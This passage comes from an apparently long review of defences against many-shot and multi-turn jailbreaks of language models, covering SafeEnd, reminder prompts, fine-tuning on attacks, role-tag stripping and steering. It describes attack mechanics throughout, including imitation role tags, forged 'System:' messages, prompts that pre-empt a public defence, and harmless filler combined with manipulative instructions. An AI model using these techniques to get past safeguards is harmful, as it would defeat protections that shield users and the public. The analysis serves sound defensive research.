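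In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, with the constants used earlier (a starting value of −4, and shots that count as the square root of their number), 256 harmful examples bring the total to −4 + 16 = 12. For the asymmetry in step 6 to bring the total back below zero, a single safe example would have to count for more than 12 times as much as the first harmful one. If all harmful examples counted equally, the factor would have to be much larger. Chen and colleagues infer the asymmetry from earlier work in which a single example restored the safety of a fine-tuned model, and they don't compare the sizes of the two updates directly.

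A simpler explanation is that the model reads a refusal just before replying and continues in the same way. The format may help, because every question in Chen and colleagues' harmful examples opened with "How can I", and so does the question in the safe example, which makes it look like the next in the same series. If this is the reason, SafeEnd might do worse against examples written in another style or language. They acknowledge that their account of the model's computation is an approximation. The defence may still work if the account is wrong, but developers then couldn't use it to predict where the defence will fail.

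### Attack curves with SafeEnd

Chen and colleagues ran many-shot attacks of 32 to 256 shots on four models:

| Model | Attack success without a defence | Highest success with SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | peaked at 63.5% (64 shots) | about 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | rose from 22.0% to 39.5% | about 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | rose to 10.7% (256 shots) | about 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | rose to 12.1% (256 shots) | about 2.5% |

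With SafeEnd, the attack success rate stayed low over the whole range, as it should with a defence against accumulation. The reduction is much more impressive on Llama and Qwen, because the other two models resisted most attacks without SafeEnd. As with the 2024 warning, the results are success rates, not likelihoods, so they don't rule out a slow loss of resistance that success rates would miss.

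The prompts were probably short for this kind of attack. They averaged 2,649 tokens for GPT-4o, one of the models in the main comparison. If that average is for 32 shots, a 256-shot prompt would have about 21,000 tokens, while Anil and colleagues' attacks reached about 70,000.

The main comparison covered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two sets of harmful requests. The four attacks were many-shot prompts, Crescendo, X-Teaming and PANDAS, a version of the many-shot attack that adds praise for the harmful answers and chooses its examples by topic. Averaged over the eight combinations of attack and request set, the success rate on Llama fell from 76.7 to about 2 percent. In-Context Defense with ten refusals left it at 66.5 percent. MTSA and MUSE, which retrain the model on multi-turn attacks, left it at 33.3 and 30.3 percent.

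SafeEnd also reduced the success rates of Crescendo and X-Teaming to zero on all four models and both sets of requests. Without it, Crescendo succeeded against GPT-4o on every request in one set. No other defence described so far came close, not even X-Boundary, which involved far more training.

These zeros need an independent check. Crescendo and X-Teaming normally adapt to the model's replies, but Chen and colleagues don't say whether their attackers faced the defended model from the first turn or the researchers added the safe example to finished attack conversations. In the second case, the attackers couldn't adapt to the defended model's refusals.

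The shot counts are also inconsistent. Chen and colleagues label their main results as a 32-shot test, but the undefended rate they give there for Llama, 63.5 percent, is the rate they report elsewhere for 64 shots. For Qwen they give 39.5 percent, the highest point on a curve that starts at 22.0 percent. The main results may therefore use the shot count at which each model did worst. This wouldn't weaken the case for SafeEnd, but anyone comparing it with another defence at 32 shots would overstate the improvement.

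### Harmless prompts with the example attached

Chen and colleagues found little sign that putting an example of a refusal at the end of every prompt makes a model refuse too much or answer the wrong question. Llama's refusals of harmless requests rose from 9.0 to 9.2 percent on XSTest and from 8.0 to 8.4 percent on OKTest, a set of everyday questions. With MUSE, Llama refused 28 percent on XSTest and 17 percent on OKTest. Qwen's refusals on OKTest doubled, but only from 1.6 to 3.2 percent.

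The effect on long harmless prompts was measured with Loong and LongBench v2, two benchmarks of questions about long documents. Scores fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points across the four models. Llama's Loong score, for example, fell from 28.4 to 28.0. Mathematics and general knowledge scores changed by similar amounts. The safe example added about 0.05 seconds to the time taken to reply to a 64-shot prompt.

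All of these tests end in a clear question or task unrelated to the example. They leave out users who send many harmless examples on a sensitive subject, such as a moderator who gives a model 100 labelled insults and asks it to label the next one. That prompt looks much like a many-shot attack. They also leave out long conversations with legitimate requests about dark subjects. Chen and colleagues don't say whether the example should stay in the history after each reply. If it did, a 40-turn conversation would contain 40 refusals that nobody had asked for.

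### Whether drift settles

A service can add text at any turn of a conversation. Whether it needs to keep doing so depends on whether a model that has drifted from its instructions keeps getting worse. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that such a model usually doesn't.

They measured drift at each turn as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which served as a model that keeps to the goal. The divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points over eight turns, while the user pressed for a more conversational tone and personal anecdotes. In the other, models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging an item or changing a flight.

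The divergence moved up and down within a band and didn't climb steadily. Dongre and colleagues describe it with a simple rule, in which D is the divergence and a and b are fitted numbers:

change in D at the next turn = a + b · D + noise

When b is negative, a large divergence D tends to shrink, and D settles where a + bD is zero, at D* = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.202 and b was −1.432, so D* is about 20.4. On this account, a reminder of the goal lowers D*.

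The evidence for reminders is mixed. In the customer conversations, restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 7.5 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, 6.5 percent for Qwen 2 7B and 11.8 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. A judge model's scores for staying on goal rose by about 0.5 to 0.7 out of 5. But in some cases drift resumed after the reminder. With reminders, the fitted level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B.

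The fitted rule is also weak evidence that a force pulls the model back. If the divergence at each turn were independent noise around a fixed average, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the fit would give b = −1. For the larger Llama, b was −1.05 without reminders and −1.01 with them, so its drift looks like fluctuation around a constant level.

For the smaller Llama with reminders, b was −2.444. Under the rule, each turn multiplies the distance from D* by 1 + b, here −1.444, so the swings would grow and the model would not settle at the level of 17.6. These numbers may mean little, because the fits came from very short conversations. Dongre and colleagues do show that divergence stayed within a band for eight to ten turns.

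That span is short compared with Salmani and Lewis's conversations, in which safety was still declining at depth 101. If harmful behaviour levelled out below the point at which an attack works, an attacker would gain nothing by continuing. Dongre and colleagues measured how well models kept to a harmless task and left safety-critical settings to future work, so their result can't show that harmful behaviour levels out in this way.

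### When to remind a model, and what to say

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (September 2026), Leins, Haase and colleagues compared reminders over longer conversations. They use "persona drift" to mean losing a role assigned by a prompt, which differs from Lu and colleagues' use of the term. Their models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B) played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, 14 of them by the student.

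Every four turns, four judge models rated the student's last few messages on an 18-item questionnaire for ADHD symptoms, scored from 0 to 54. The researchers varied the content and timing of the reminders. Each reminder was either the same two sentences pointing back to the system prompt or the full description of the role. Reminders came either on a fixed schedule, after turns 8, 16 and 24, or adaptively, whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its value after turn 4.

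They also tried an adaptive reminder. A separate model read the last four messages and the score for each symptom, then wrote two to four sentences about the behaviour that had faded. The last column of the table shows how much the decline slowed from turn 8 onward, compared with no reminder.

| Reminder | Timing | First score | Final score | Slower decline by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
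| Two fixed sentences | fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two fixed sentences | adaptive | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full role description | fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full role description | adaptive | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction | adaptive | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

All of the reminders slowed the model's drift from its role, but none stopped it. Without reminders, the score was still falling at turn 28, whereas the scores Dongre and colleagues saw stayed within a level band. Leins and colleagues point out that the two measures differ. They also suggest that a customer's task may keep bringing the goal back into the conversation, while a friend's questions about school don't restate the student's symptoms.

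Adaptive timing had no clear overall advantage. An adaptive reminder has to wait until the drift is large enough to detect, and in this experiment it didn't reduce interruptions either. Conversations with the adaptive two-sentence reminder received a median of five reminders, the maximum, compared with three under the fixed schedule. Repeating the full role worked somewhat better than the two-sentence reminder, but the advantage was not statistically significant in separate analyses of strong and moderate versions of the role.

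The specific instruction did far better than the rest, but it combined recent messages, symptom scores and a second model, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The second model also saw scores on the same questionnaire that the judges used to measure the result, so it may partly have taught the student to score well on that questionnaire. Leins and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the finding as exploratory.

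The effect of the fixed reminders didn't last. Each one stayed in the context for a single reply and then disappeared from the history. The average score changed little across the four-turn stretches that contained a reminder (−0.55 points for the two-sentence reminder and +0.82 for the full role), but fell by about 5 points across stretches without one. The stretches without a reminder include the steep early decline, which exaggerates the contrast. Even so, a defence built this way would probably have to add its text at every turn or almost every turn. When Leins and colleagues raised the number of fixed reminders from three to five, the final loss in score was only slightly smaller.

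### From keeping a role to resisting an attack

Neither Dongre and colleagues nor Leins and colleagues tested reminders against anyone trying to make the model do harm, so it is an inference that these reminders help against jailbreaks. The inference has some support, as Leins and colleagues cite Xie and colleagues (2023), who found that reminding ChatGPT of its identity made it significantly less susceptible to jailbreaks.

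In the student conversations, though, the reminder had to keep an unusual character from fading. A jailbreak defence has to prevent the opposite drift, keeping the default assistant in place while someone pulls the model toward another character. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work in which models eventually slid back to their default way of responding as conversations grew, which would help a defender. Lu and colleagues' insider-trading broker also became more like the assistant after a few ordinary questions.

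But an attacker can also send reminders by restating the harmful role in every message they write. If repeating a full role description slows the loss of the role by more than a third, it should also help a harmful role persist. The service, however, can place its text last, after the user's message, and SafeEnd's position test suggests this is a large advantage.

The specific instruction would be harder to turn into a defence than might be expected from its 87 percent result, because the model that wrote it had a questionnaire listing the behaviour to look for. A safety monitor would have to notice for itself that a conversation about heist films was becoming a plan. Husieva and Alvarez's results suggest that a monitor that saw only the last four messages would miss much of the escalation in a Crescendo attack.

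### Competing with the rest of the context

Added text is one of many influences on the reply, and the strength of its influence depends partly on its position. The safety instruction in *Constitutional adapters*, for example, had less effect as more padding followed it. Placing the text last avoids that problem but puts it between the user's message and the reply. Chen and colleagues warn that their example may interact badly with an application's own formatting or system prompt.

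An attacker who knows the text can also prepare for it. SafeEnd's example is public and fixed, so a prompt could tell the model in advance to ignore it or treat it as part of a test. Chen and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work, and Anil and colleagues mention only that they were watching for variations of the attack that might evade detection. A service could vary the wording, but an attacker can still prepare for the general method without knowing the exact text.

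Reminders have another weakness if the model can't tell who wrote them. Leins and colleagues delivered theirs as a user message that began with "System:". Any user can type that, so a model that obeys such messages would also obey a forged one telling it that the rules had changed.

In fiction and long work, the effect of these defences depends largely on what the added text says. A warning that the next question may be a trick is out of place forty messages into a crime novel, and a refusal at the end of each prompt might make a villain more cautious. Leins and colleagues kept their reminders out of the visible conversation, but they did not evaluate how natural the replies sounded. In their study, a reminder changed the character's behaviour in the next reply, as intended, and a reminder that the model is a helpful assistant would also change the next reply of a model playing a pirate.

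A fiction platform would do better to remind the model of a content limit, such as a ban on working instructions for a weapon in any scene, without mentioning the character. This reminder would also be closer to the specific instruction in Leins and colleagues' comparison than to the general ones, which had less effect. Nobody appears to have tested such a reminder over a long story or measured whether writers notice it.

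## Fine-tuning on many-shot prompts and stripping role tags

A warning or a safe example protects a model only while it is in the prompt. Further safety training could build resistance into the model itself, but when Anil and colleagues tried this on models from the Claude 2.0 family in 2024, it only increased the number of examples the attack needed. The training raised the intercept of the many-shot curve and left the slope almost unchanged.

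The researchers first measured the effect of ordinary safety training. This included supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce good replies, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from the scores a second model gives its replies. They then added many-shot attacks of up to ten shots to the training data, each ending in a harmless reply. In the reinforcement learning version, the model wrote its own replies to these attacks and was penalised for harmful ones. Increasing the share of many-shot attacks to as much as half of the training prompts did not meaningfully change the outcome.

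After the fine-tuning, adding more examples of an assistant replying harmlessly to the prompt no longer made a harmless reply more likely, because the model had already learned to give such replies. Adding more harmful examples still made harmful answers more likely. Anil and colleagues left open the possibility that a qualitatively different kind of fine-tuning would do better.

Ackerman and Panickssery report that their fine-tuning flattened the harmful curve on Llama 3.1 8B, and that the model could still learn harmless tasks from examples. Panickssery had also worked on the 2024 study.

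### What the model trained on

Role tags matter to this defence because a model learns in post-training that text tagged as the assistant's is its own and follows its rules, while text tagged as the user's can contain anything. An attacker who puts genuine tags around invented exchanges therefore makes the replies in them look like the model's own.

An attacker can get around input sanitisation by imitating the tags it removes, so Ackerman and Panickssery used Llama's real tags in only half of their training attacks. The other half used invented tags, such as the word "Assistant" in brackets, inside a single user message. The invented tags stayed the same throughout some prompts and varied within others, which made little difference.

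The attacks covered two kinds of bad behaviour, answering harmful questions and insulting the user. For each prompt length, the researchers chose 24 final questions and put other bad exchanges from the same collection before each one. Lengths ran from 8 to 49 shots for harmful questions and from 8 to 65 for insults. The researchers replaced the bad answer to each final question with a refusal or a polite reply. If they used every length in those ranges, they made 2,400 attacks, about 60 percent of the roughly 4,000 training examples.

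They calculated the training loss only on the final reply, so the model read the bad answers earlier in the prompt without learning to produce them. In a separate experiment they also calculated the loss on some of the invented replies, hoping the model would learn to tell fake assistant text from real. This flattened the slopes very well, and the model still did well on the other tests, but they abandoned the method because a model trained to predict harmful answers might learn to give them.

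Most of the remaining examples were ordinary conversations on science and everyday subjects, with up to 40 exchanges each. Without them, the model might have learned to refuse any long prompt. To preserve in-context learning, the researchers also included a few number-sequence puzzles that the model could solve only from examples in the prompt. They updated all of the model's layers in a single pass through the data.

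### Slopes and intercepts on four test sets

Ackerman and Panickssery tested the model on unseen examples from the two training collections, here called Harmful1 and Insults, and on two sets of harmful questions from other sources, Harmful2 and Harmful3. They averaged the NLL of the harmful answer over its tokens, took the logarithm, and fitted a line against the logarithm of the number of shots. Each cell below gives the slope, then the intercept.

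| Test set | Tags stripped, no fine-tuning | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | −0.022, 0.05 | −0.011, 0.10 | −0.013, 0.10 |
| Harmful2 | −0.003, 0.18 | +0.010, 0.16 | +0.003, 0.21 |
| Harmful3 | −0.007, 0.19 | +0.002, 0.16 | +0.001, 0.18 |
| Insults | −0.013, 0.37 | +0.001, 0.35 | +0.005, 0.37 |

Fine-tuning removed the downward slope on three of the sets, including the two that were not in the training data. On those three, extra bad examples made the harmful answer slightly less likely. On Harmful1, the slope remained but was half as steep as with tag stripping alone.

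Even slopes this small can matter, because the NLL here is an average per token and the effect adds up over an answer. If the NLL falls from 1.05 to 0.90 per token, a 100-token answer becomes about three million times more likely.

Stripping the tags changed the slopes less consistently. It flattened them on the three sets of harmful questions, but on Insults the undefended model also had a slope of −0.013. Anil and colleagues also found that changing the tags in their insult prompts moved only the intercept. It moved the wrong way, and the altered prompts seemed to work better against Claude 2.0. They suggested that unfamiliar formats might fall outside the material used in safety training. Llama's tags are special tokens that ordinary text can't reproduce, which may be why imitations worked less well on Llama.

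Combining the two defences added little to fine-tuning alone. With the longest prompts, harmful answers were equally likely under both approaches on Harmful1, and slightly less likely under the combination on the other sets.

A flatter fitted line doesn't necessarily mean a smaller exponent, because a larger constant K in the power law would look much the same over 48 shots. Either change would be an improvement.

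### Judged replies at 48 shots

Ackerman and Panickssery also had the models write answers to 100 attacks of the greatest length from each set (48 shots for most sets and 28 for Harmful3). Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each answer was appropriate. The table gives the percentage that Claude judged appropriate.

| Test set | No defence | Tags stripped | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
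| Harmful1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

GPT-4 Turbo's figures were within three points of Claude's, except on Insults with stripped tags, where it judged 46 percent of the answers appropriate.

On the harmful questions, stripping the tags was enough, and fine-tuning added no measurable benefit at this length. The effect of fine-tuning is visible on the insults set, where the final question is harmless and gives the model no reason to refuse. The model has to drop an abusive manner that the whole prompt has established, which is closer to resisting persona drift than to refusing a dangerous request.

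The protection from stripping tags also seems to fade as insults accumulate. Claude judged 49 percent of the undefended model's answers appropriate after four shots with imitation tags, and 27 percent after 48. Anil and colleagues found that as examples accumulated, a model's representations of unfamiliar tags came to resemble those of the real user and assistant tags. A long prompt may therefore teach the model what the attacker's tags stand for, which could explain the decline.

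Sanitisation also cleans only the text that users type. The simplest many-shot attack requires access to a model's programming interface, where a customer can submit an invented conversation history. Anil and colleagues note that the ChatGPT and Claude websites don't allow this. A service that accepts a conversation history can't simply strip the tags from it, because the model needs them to identify who wrote each message, so of the two defences only fine-tuning helps there.

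Fine-tuning also carries over to downloaded copies of an open-weight model, whereas whoever runs each copy has to apply sanitisation themselves. But a hostile user can undo safety fine-tuning by training the model further, as Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge.

### How many shots the tuned model might withstand

On Harmful1, the tuned model's NLL per token still falls as shots are added, so a long enough prompt should jailbreak it. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks on that set begin when the NLL per token falls to about 1.0. They expect the tuned model to reach that level at about 2^8 (256) shots, or about 32,000 tokens.

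Checking this estimate requires the bases of the logarithms. The base used for the NLL doesn't matter here, because the logarithm of 1 is 0 in any base. For the number of shots, base 2 fits the published figures best, so the slope is the change per doubling of the number of shots. On Insults with stripped tags, for example, the line starts at 0.37 and falls by 0.013 per doubling. At 48 shots, or 5.6 doublings, it should reach 0.30, close to the measured 0.29. Natural logarithms would give 0.32 and base 10 would give 0.35.

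At 48 shots on Harmful1, the tuned model's measured value was 0.03. If it fell by 0.011 with each doubling of the number of shots, it would reach 0 after 2.7 more doublings, at about 320 shots. Starting from the fitted intercept of 0.10 instead gives about 550 shots, so the estimate of 2^8 is roughly consistent with these figures. Treating the slope as a change per unit of natural logarithm, with the same intercept, would give about 9,000.

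The threshold of 1.0 is much less well justified. Ackerman and Panickssery set it partly because the undefended model gave appropriate answers 94 percent of the time after four shots. But the two judges had rated 95 and 92 percent of its answers appropriate with no shots, so four shots had not visibly worsened them. According to its fitted line, the model with stripped tags crossed the threshold after about five shots, but it still gave appropriate answers 99 percent of the time after 48.

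The table shows how much the result depends on the threshold. It assumes that the lines for Harmful1 stay straight beyond 48 shots and that the same NLL means the same risk in both models.

| Logarithm of NLL taken as the point of failure | Reason for choosing it | Shots needed, tags stripped | Shots needed, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the published estimate | about 5 | about 320 |
| −0.06 | the model with stripped tags was still 99% appropriate here | 48 | about 14,000 |
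| −0.11 | the undefended model was only 56% appropriate here | about 230 | about 325,000 |

The published estimate is probably too pessimistic about the fine-tuning, since the second and third rows are based on observed behaviour. But the exact numbers are unreliable. If the slope were −0.013, the edge of its confidence interval, the 14,000 in the second row would fall to about 6,000.

Ackerman and Panickssery are somewhat reassured that 32,000 tokens is about four times the model's context window, which they give as 8,192 tokens. That window size appears to be a mistake, and it matches the earlier Llama 3 models. Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, and Chen and colleagues attacked the 8B version with 256 shots when testing SafeEnd.

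At about 128 tokens per shot, the model's window holds roughly 1,000 shots, so the projected attack would fit easily. If the fine-tuned model fails at 320 shots, it can be jailbroken in practice, but if it takes 14,000, this attack alone can't jailbreak it. Running the attack at 100, 300 and 900 shots would show which figure is closer to the truth.

### What the training cost

On OR-Bench, the tuned model refused significantly fewer harmless requests than the original, and slightly more of the requests that a model should refuse. Fine-tuning on attacks often makes a model refuse too much, as circuit breakers trained on multi-turn attacks did. The ordinary conversations in the training set may have helped avoid this, since they rewarded the model for answering.

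Fine-tuning also preserved in-context learning. The test gave the model 1 to 64 examples and no instructions. Each example was a row of 16 ones and zeros followed by the words "even" and "odd" in the matching order. The tuned model inferred the rule as well as the original did.

The puzzle is a narrow test, though, because the training set also contained number puzzles and nothing in the task resembles an attack. Harmless requests that look like attacks are harder. For example, a comedian might paste in 40 lines of insult comedy and ask for another, and the training taught the model to abandon that pattern. Ackerman and Panickssery did not test such requests or any long role-play.

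Scores on MT-Bench, a standard test of conversation, didn't change. The clearest drawback appeared in long harmless conversations, where the judges preferred the original model's replies to the tuned model's. One judge chose the original in 53 percent of pairs and the tuned model in 22 percent. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and the remaining 25 percent are probably pairs in which that judge's choice changed with the order.

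The published examples suggest that the judges were reacting to style. When asked how to reduce the risk of diabetes, the original model gave a numbered list that included a weekly exercise target, while the tuned model gave two sentences of general advice. The tuned model's refusals, however, explained more than the original's brief apologies, and the judges preferred them. The ordinary conversations in the training data probably contained shorter replies than Llama's own, and the model learned to imitate them.

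When the judges scored each reply on its own, the difference was smaller. On real multi-turn conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, Claude rated 88 percent of the tuned model's replies appropriate and 93 percent of the original's. GPT-4 Turbo rated 69 percent of the tuned model's replies appropriate and 78 percent of the original's. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the two models were equally likely to reply appropriately.

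That conclusion is a little too strong. The confidence intervals imply about 100 conversations, and GPT-4 Turbo's interval runs from a loss of 21 points to a gain of 3. A test of this size could easily miss a real drop of five or ten points. Both judges' results also pointed in the same direction, but because they scored the same replies, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate tests.

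The researchers expect a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations to fix the change in style, which is plausible because the set was small. Until someone tries this, the known drawback is that the model replies more briefly, and perhaps less well, in the long conversations the defence is supposed to protect.

### Steering the model's sense of who is speaking

Ackerman and Panickssery also tried activation steering, without success. They aimed to make the model represent the invented replies as a user's writing, which might make it less likely to continue them as its own.

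They used three directions that might carry this information:

- a "self-recognition" vector from their earlier work on how a model recognises text it wrote itself;
- the difference between the model's activations on the real user tags and on the real assistant tags;
- the difference between its activations on text inside user tags and on text inside assistant tags.

They added these vectors to the tokens the model generated, which is ordinary steering, and to the prompt tokens, which they call colouring. They intervened at many layers and set the strength in several ways. Some versions used a fixed size and others a percentage of the activation's length. Another replaced the activation's existing component along the direction with a chosen value.

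In every version and at every strength, the vector was either too weak to affect the jailbreak or strong enough to disrupt both the jailbreak and the model's normal use of its context.

One possible explanation was that the vectors acted as noise because the model had not been trained with them used in this way. To test this, the researchers added the vectors during fine-tuning on the attacks, so that the model could learn to use them. They also tried random vectors to represent "user" and "assistant", chosen to avoid the directions along which activations on ordinary text vary most, and vectors learned during training. None of these reliably beat fine-tuning without vectors, even in earlier versions of the training that left more room for improvement.

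Perhaps the model still couldn't tell from the attacks alone what the vectors meant, so the researchers first trained it on tasks it could solve only by learning their meaning. In one, they marked half of a list of random tokens as the user's and half as the assistant's, and asked the model to repeat the assistant's. It learned to do this perfectly and could also pick out the assistant's first or last token. But it was poor at judging whether the user or the assistant had written a whole text, and the training didn't help it refuse many-shot attacks.

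The model had therefore learned to read the vectors but not to use them to determine whether to continue a pattern. This negative result is useful because the researchers tested their own explanations for the failure and the obvious fixes didn't work. It is also surprising because stripping the tags changes the same kind of information and worked well on the harmful questions.

The failure is weaker evidence about capping and refusal steering, because Ackerman and Panickssery steered toward an idea of authorship, which neither of those methods uses. But both methods could face the same trade-off, since each has to weaken the effect of bad examples without weakening the effect of good ones. A fair test of either against many-shot prompts would include a task like the even-and-odd puzzle.

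### Why the two fine-tuning studies disagree

No published experiment seems to isolate why fine-tuning flattened the curve for Llama and not for Claude. The most obvious difference between the two studies is the length of the training attacks. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks of up to 10 shots and tested supervised fine-tuning on up to 30, so some of their test attacks were longer than any in training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on 8 to either 49 or 65 shots and tested on 0 to 48, so almost all of their test range fell within the trained range.

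Both results could therefore be right, because fine-tuning may flatten the curve over the lengths it covers and leave the slope unchanged beyond them. Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the slope might change at greater lengths and suggest training on longer attacks if it does. They also note that the 2024 study found no change of slope up to hundreds of shots, but the models in that study had not been given Ackerman and Panickssery's training.

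Repeatedly lengthening the training prompts would be a poor defence in the long run, because an attacker could always use a longer one. It might be good enough for a model with a fixed context window, if the developer has the budget to train on prompts that fill it. A simple experiment would be to train one copy of Llama on attacks of up to 10 shots and another on attacks of up to 49, then test both on attacks of several hundred shots.

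The models also differ in size. Llama 3.1 8B is small, and the larger Claude 2.0 models had steeper curves, so its curve may have been easier to flatten. Repeating the training on a model with at least 70 billion parameters would show whether the result applies to the systems most people use.

Developers of those systems may already train on many-shot prompts. In the April 2024 announcement, Anil and colleagues say that Anthropic had added mitigations to its own systems. Outsiders can't tell from that alone whether any of those measures changed the slope.

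### Harmless filler before a harmful request

Fine-tuning on attacks full of harmful examples may not protect a model against long prompts that contain none. Kim and colleagues placed different kinds of text before 50 clearly harmful requests, which the Llama and Qwen models they tested had refused when asked directly. The added text was either harmful questions and answers, ordinary questions and answers, continuous prose or meaningless placeholder text.

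Harmless and meaningless filler weakened refusal about as much as harmful examples did, and often more in the Llama models. Kim and colleagues conclude that long prompts teach a model a general tendency to answer, whatever the examples contain. They doubt that training on harmful examples can stop these attacks.

An important limit of this evidence is that the prompts also contained a manipulative instruction that was itself a jailbreak. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to the maximum length they accept. The filler may therefore mainly weaken a model's resistance to some other trick. The case is still realistic, because an attacker can combine filler with such an instruction.

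The fine-tuned Llama model's behaviour is hard to predict when a long harmless conversation ends in a harmful request, because its training set, as described, contained no such prompts. The set paired bad examples with refusals and ordinary conversations with ordinary answers. The model could have learned to judge the last request on its own, which would also protect it against harmless filler. Or it could have learned to treat a series of bad exchanges as a signal to refuse, and filler contains no such series.

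The positive slopes are weak evidence for the second possibility. On Harmful2, more bad examples made a harmful answer less likely, so the model seems to use them as a warning. If it simply ignored the examples, the slope would be zero.

The source of the examples may also matter. Anil and colleagues generated theirs with a model that had no harmlessness training, and found that examples on other subjects worked well if they were varied enough. Kim and colleagues used public collections and found no consistent advantage from variety. They suggest that new kinds of harmful content may be more effective than material a model has already been trained on. If so, tests on public collections, including most of the tests of the fine-tuned Llama, could understate what an attacker with new examples can do. In those tests, the examples and the final request also came from the same collection, whereas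 an attacker may have no examples on the subject of the real request.

A developer could check the filler problem with little effort by adding harmless conversations that end in harmful requests to both the training set and the tests. The model might then learn to treat any long harmless conversation as suspicious. To prevent this, the training set would need at least as many long conversations that end in an ordinary request, including some about drugs, crime or violence.
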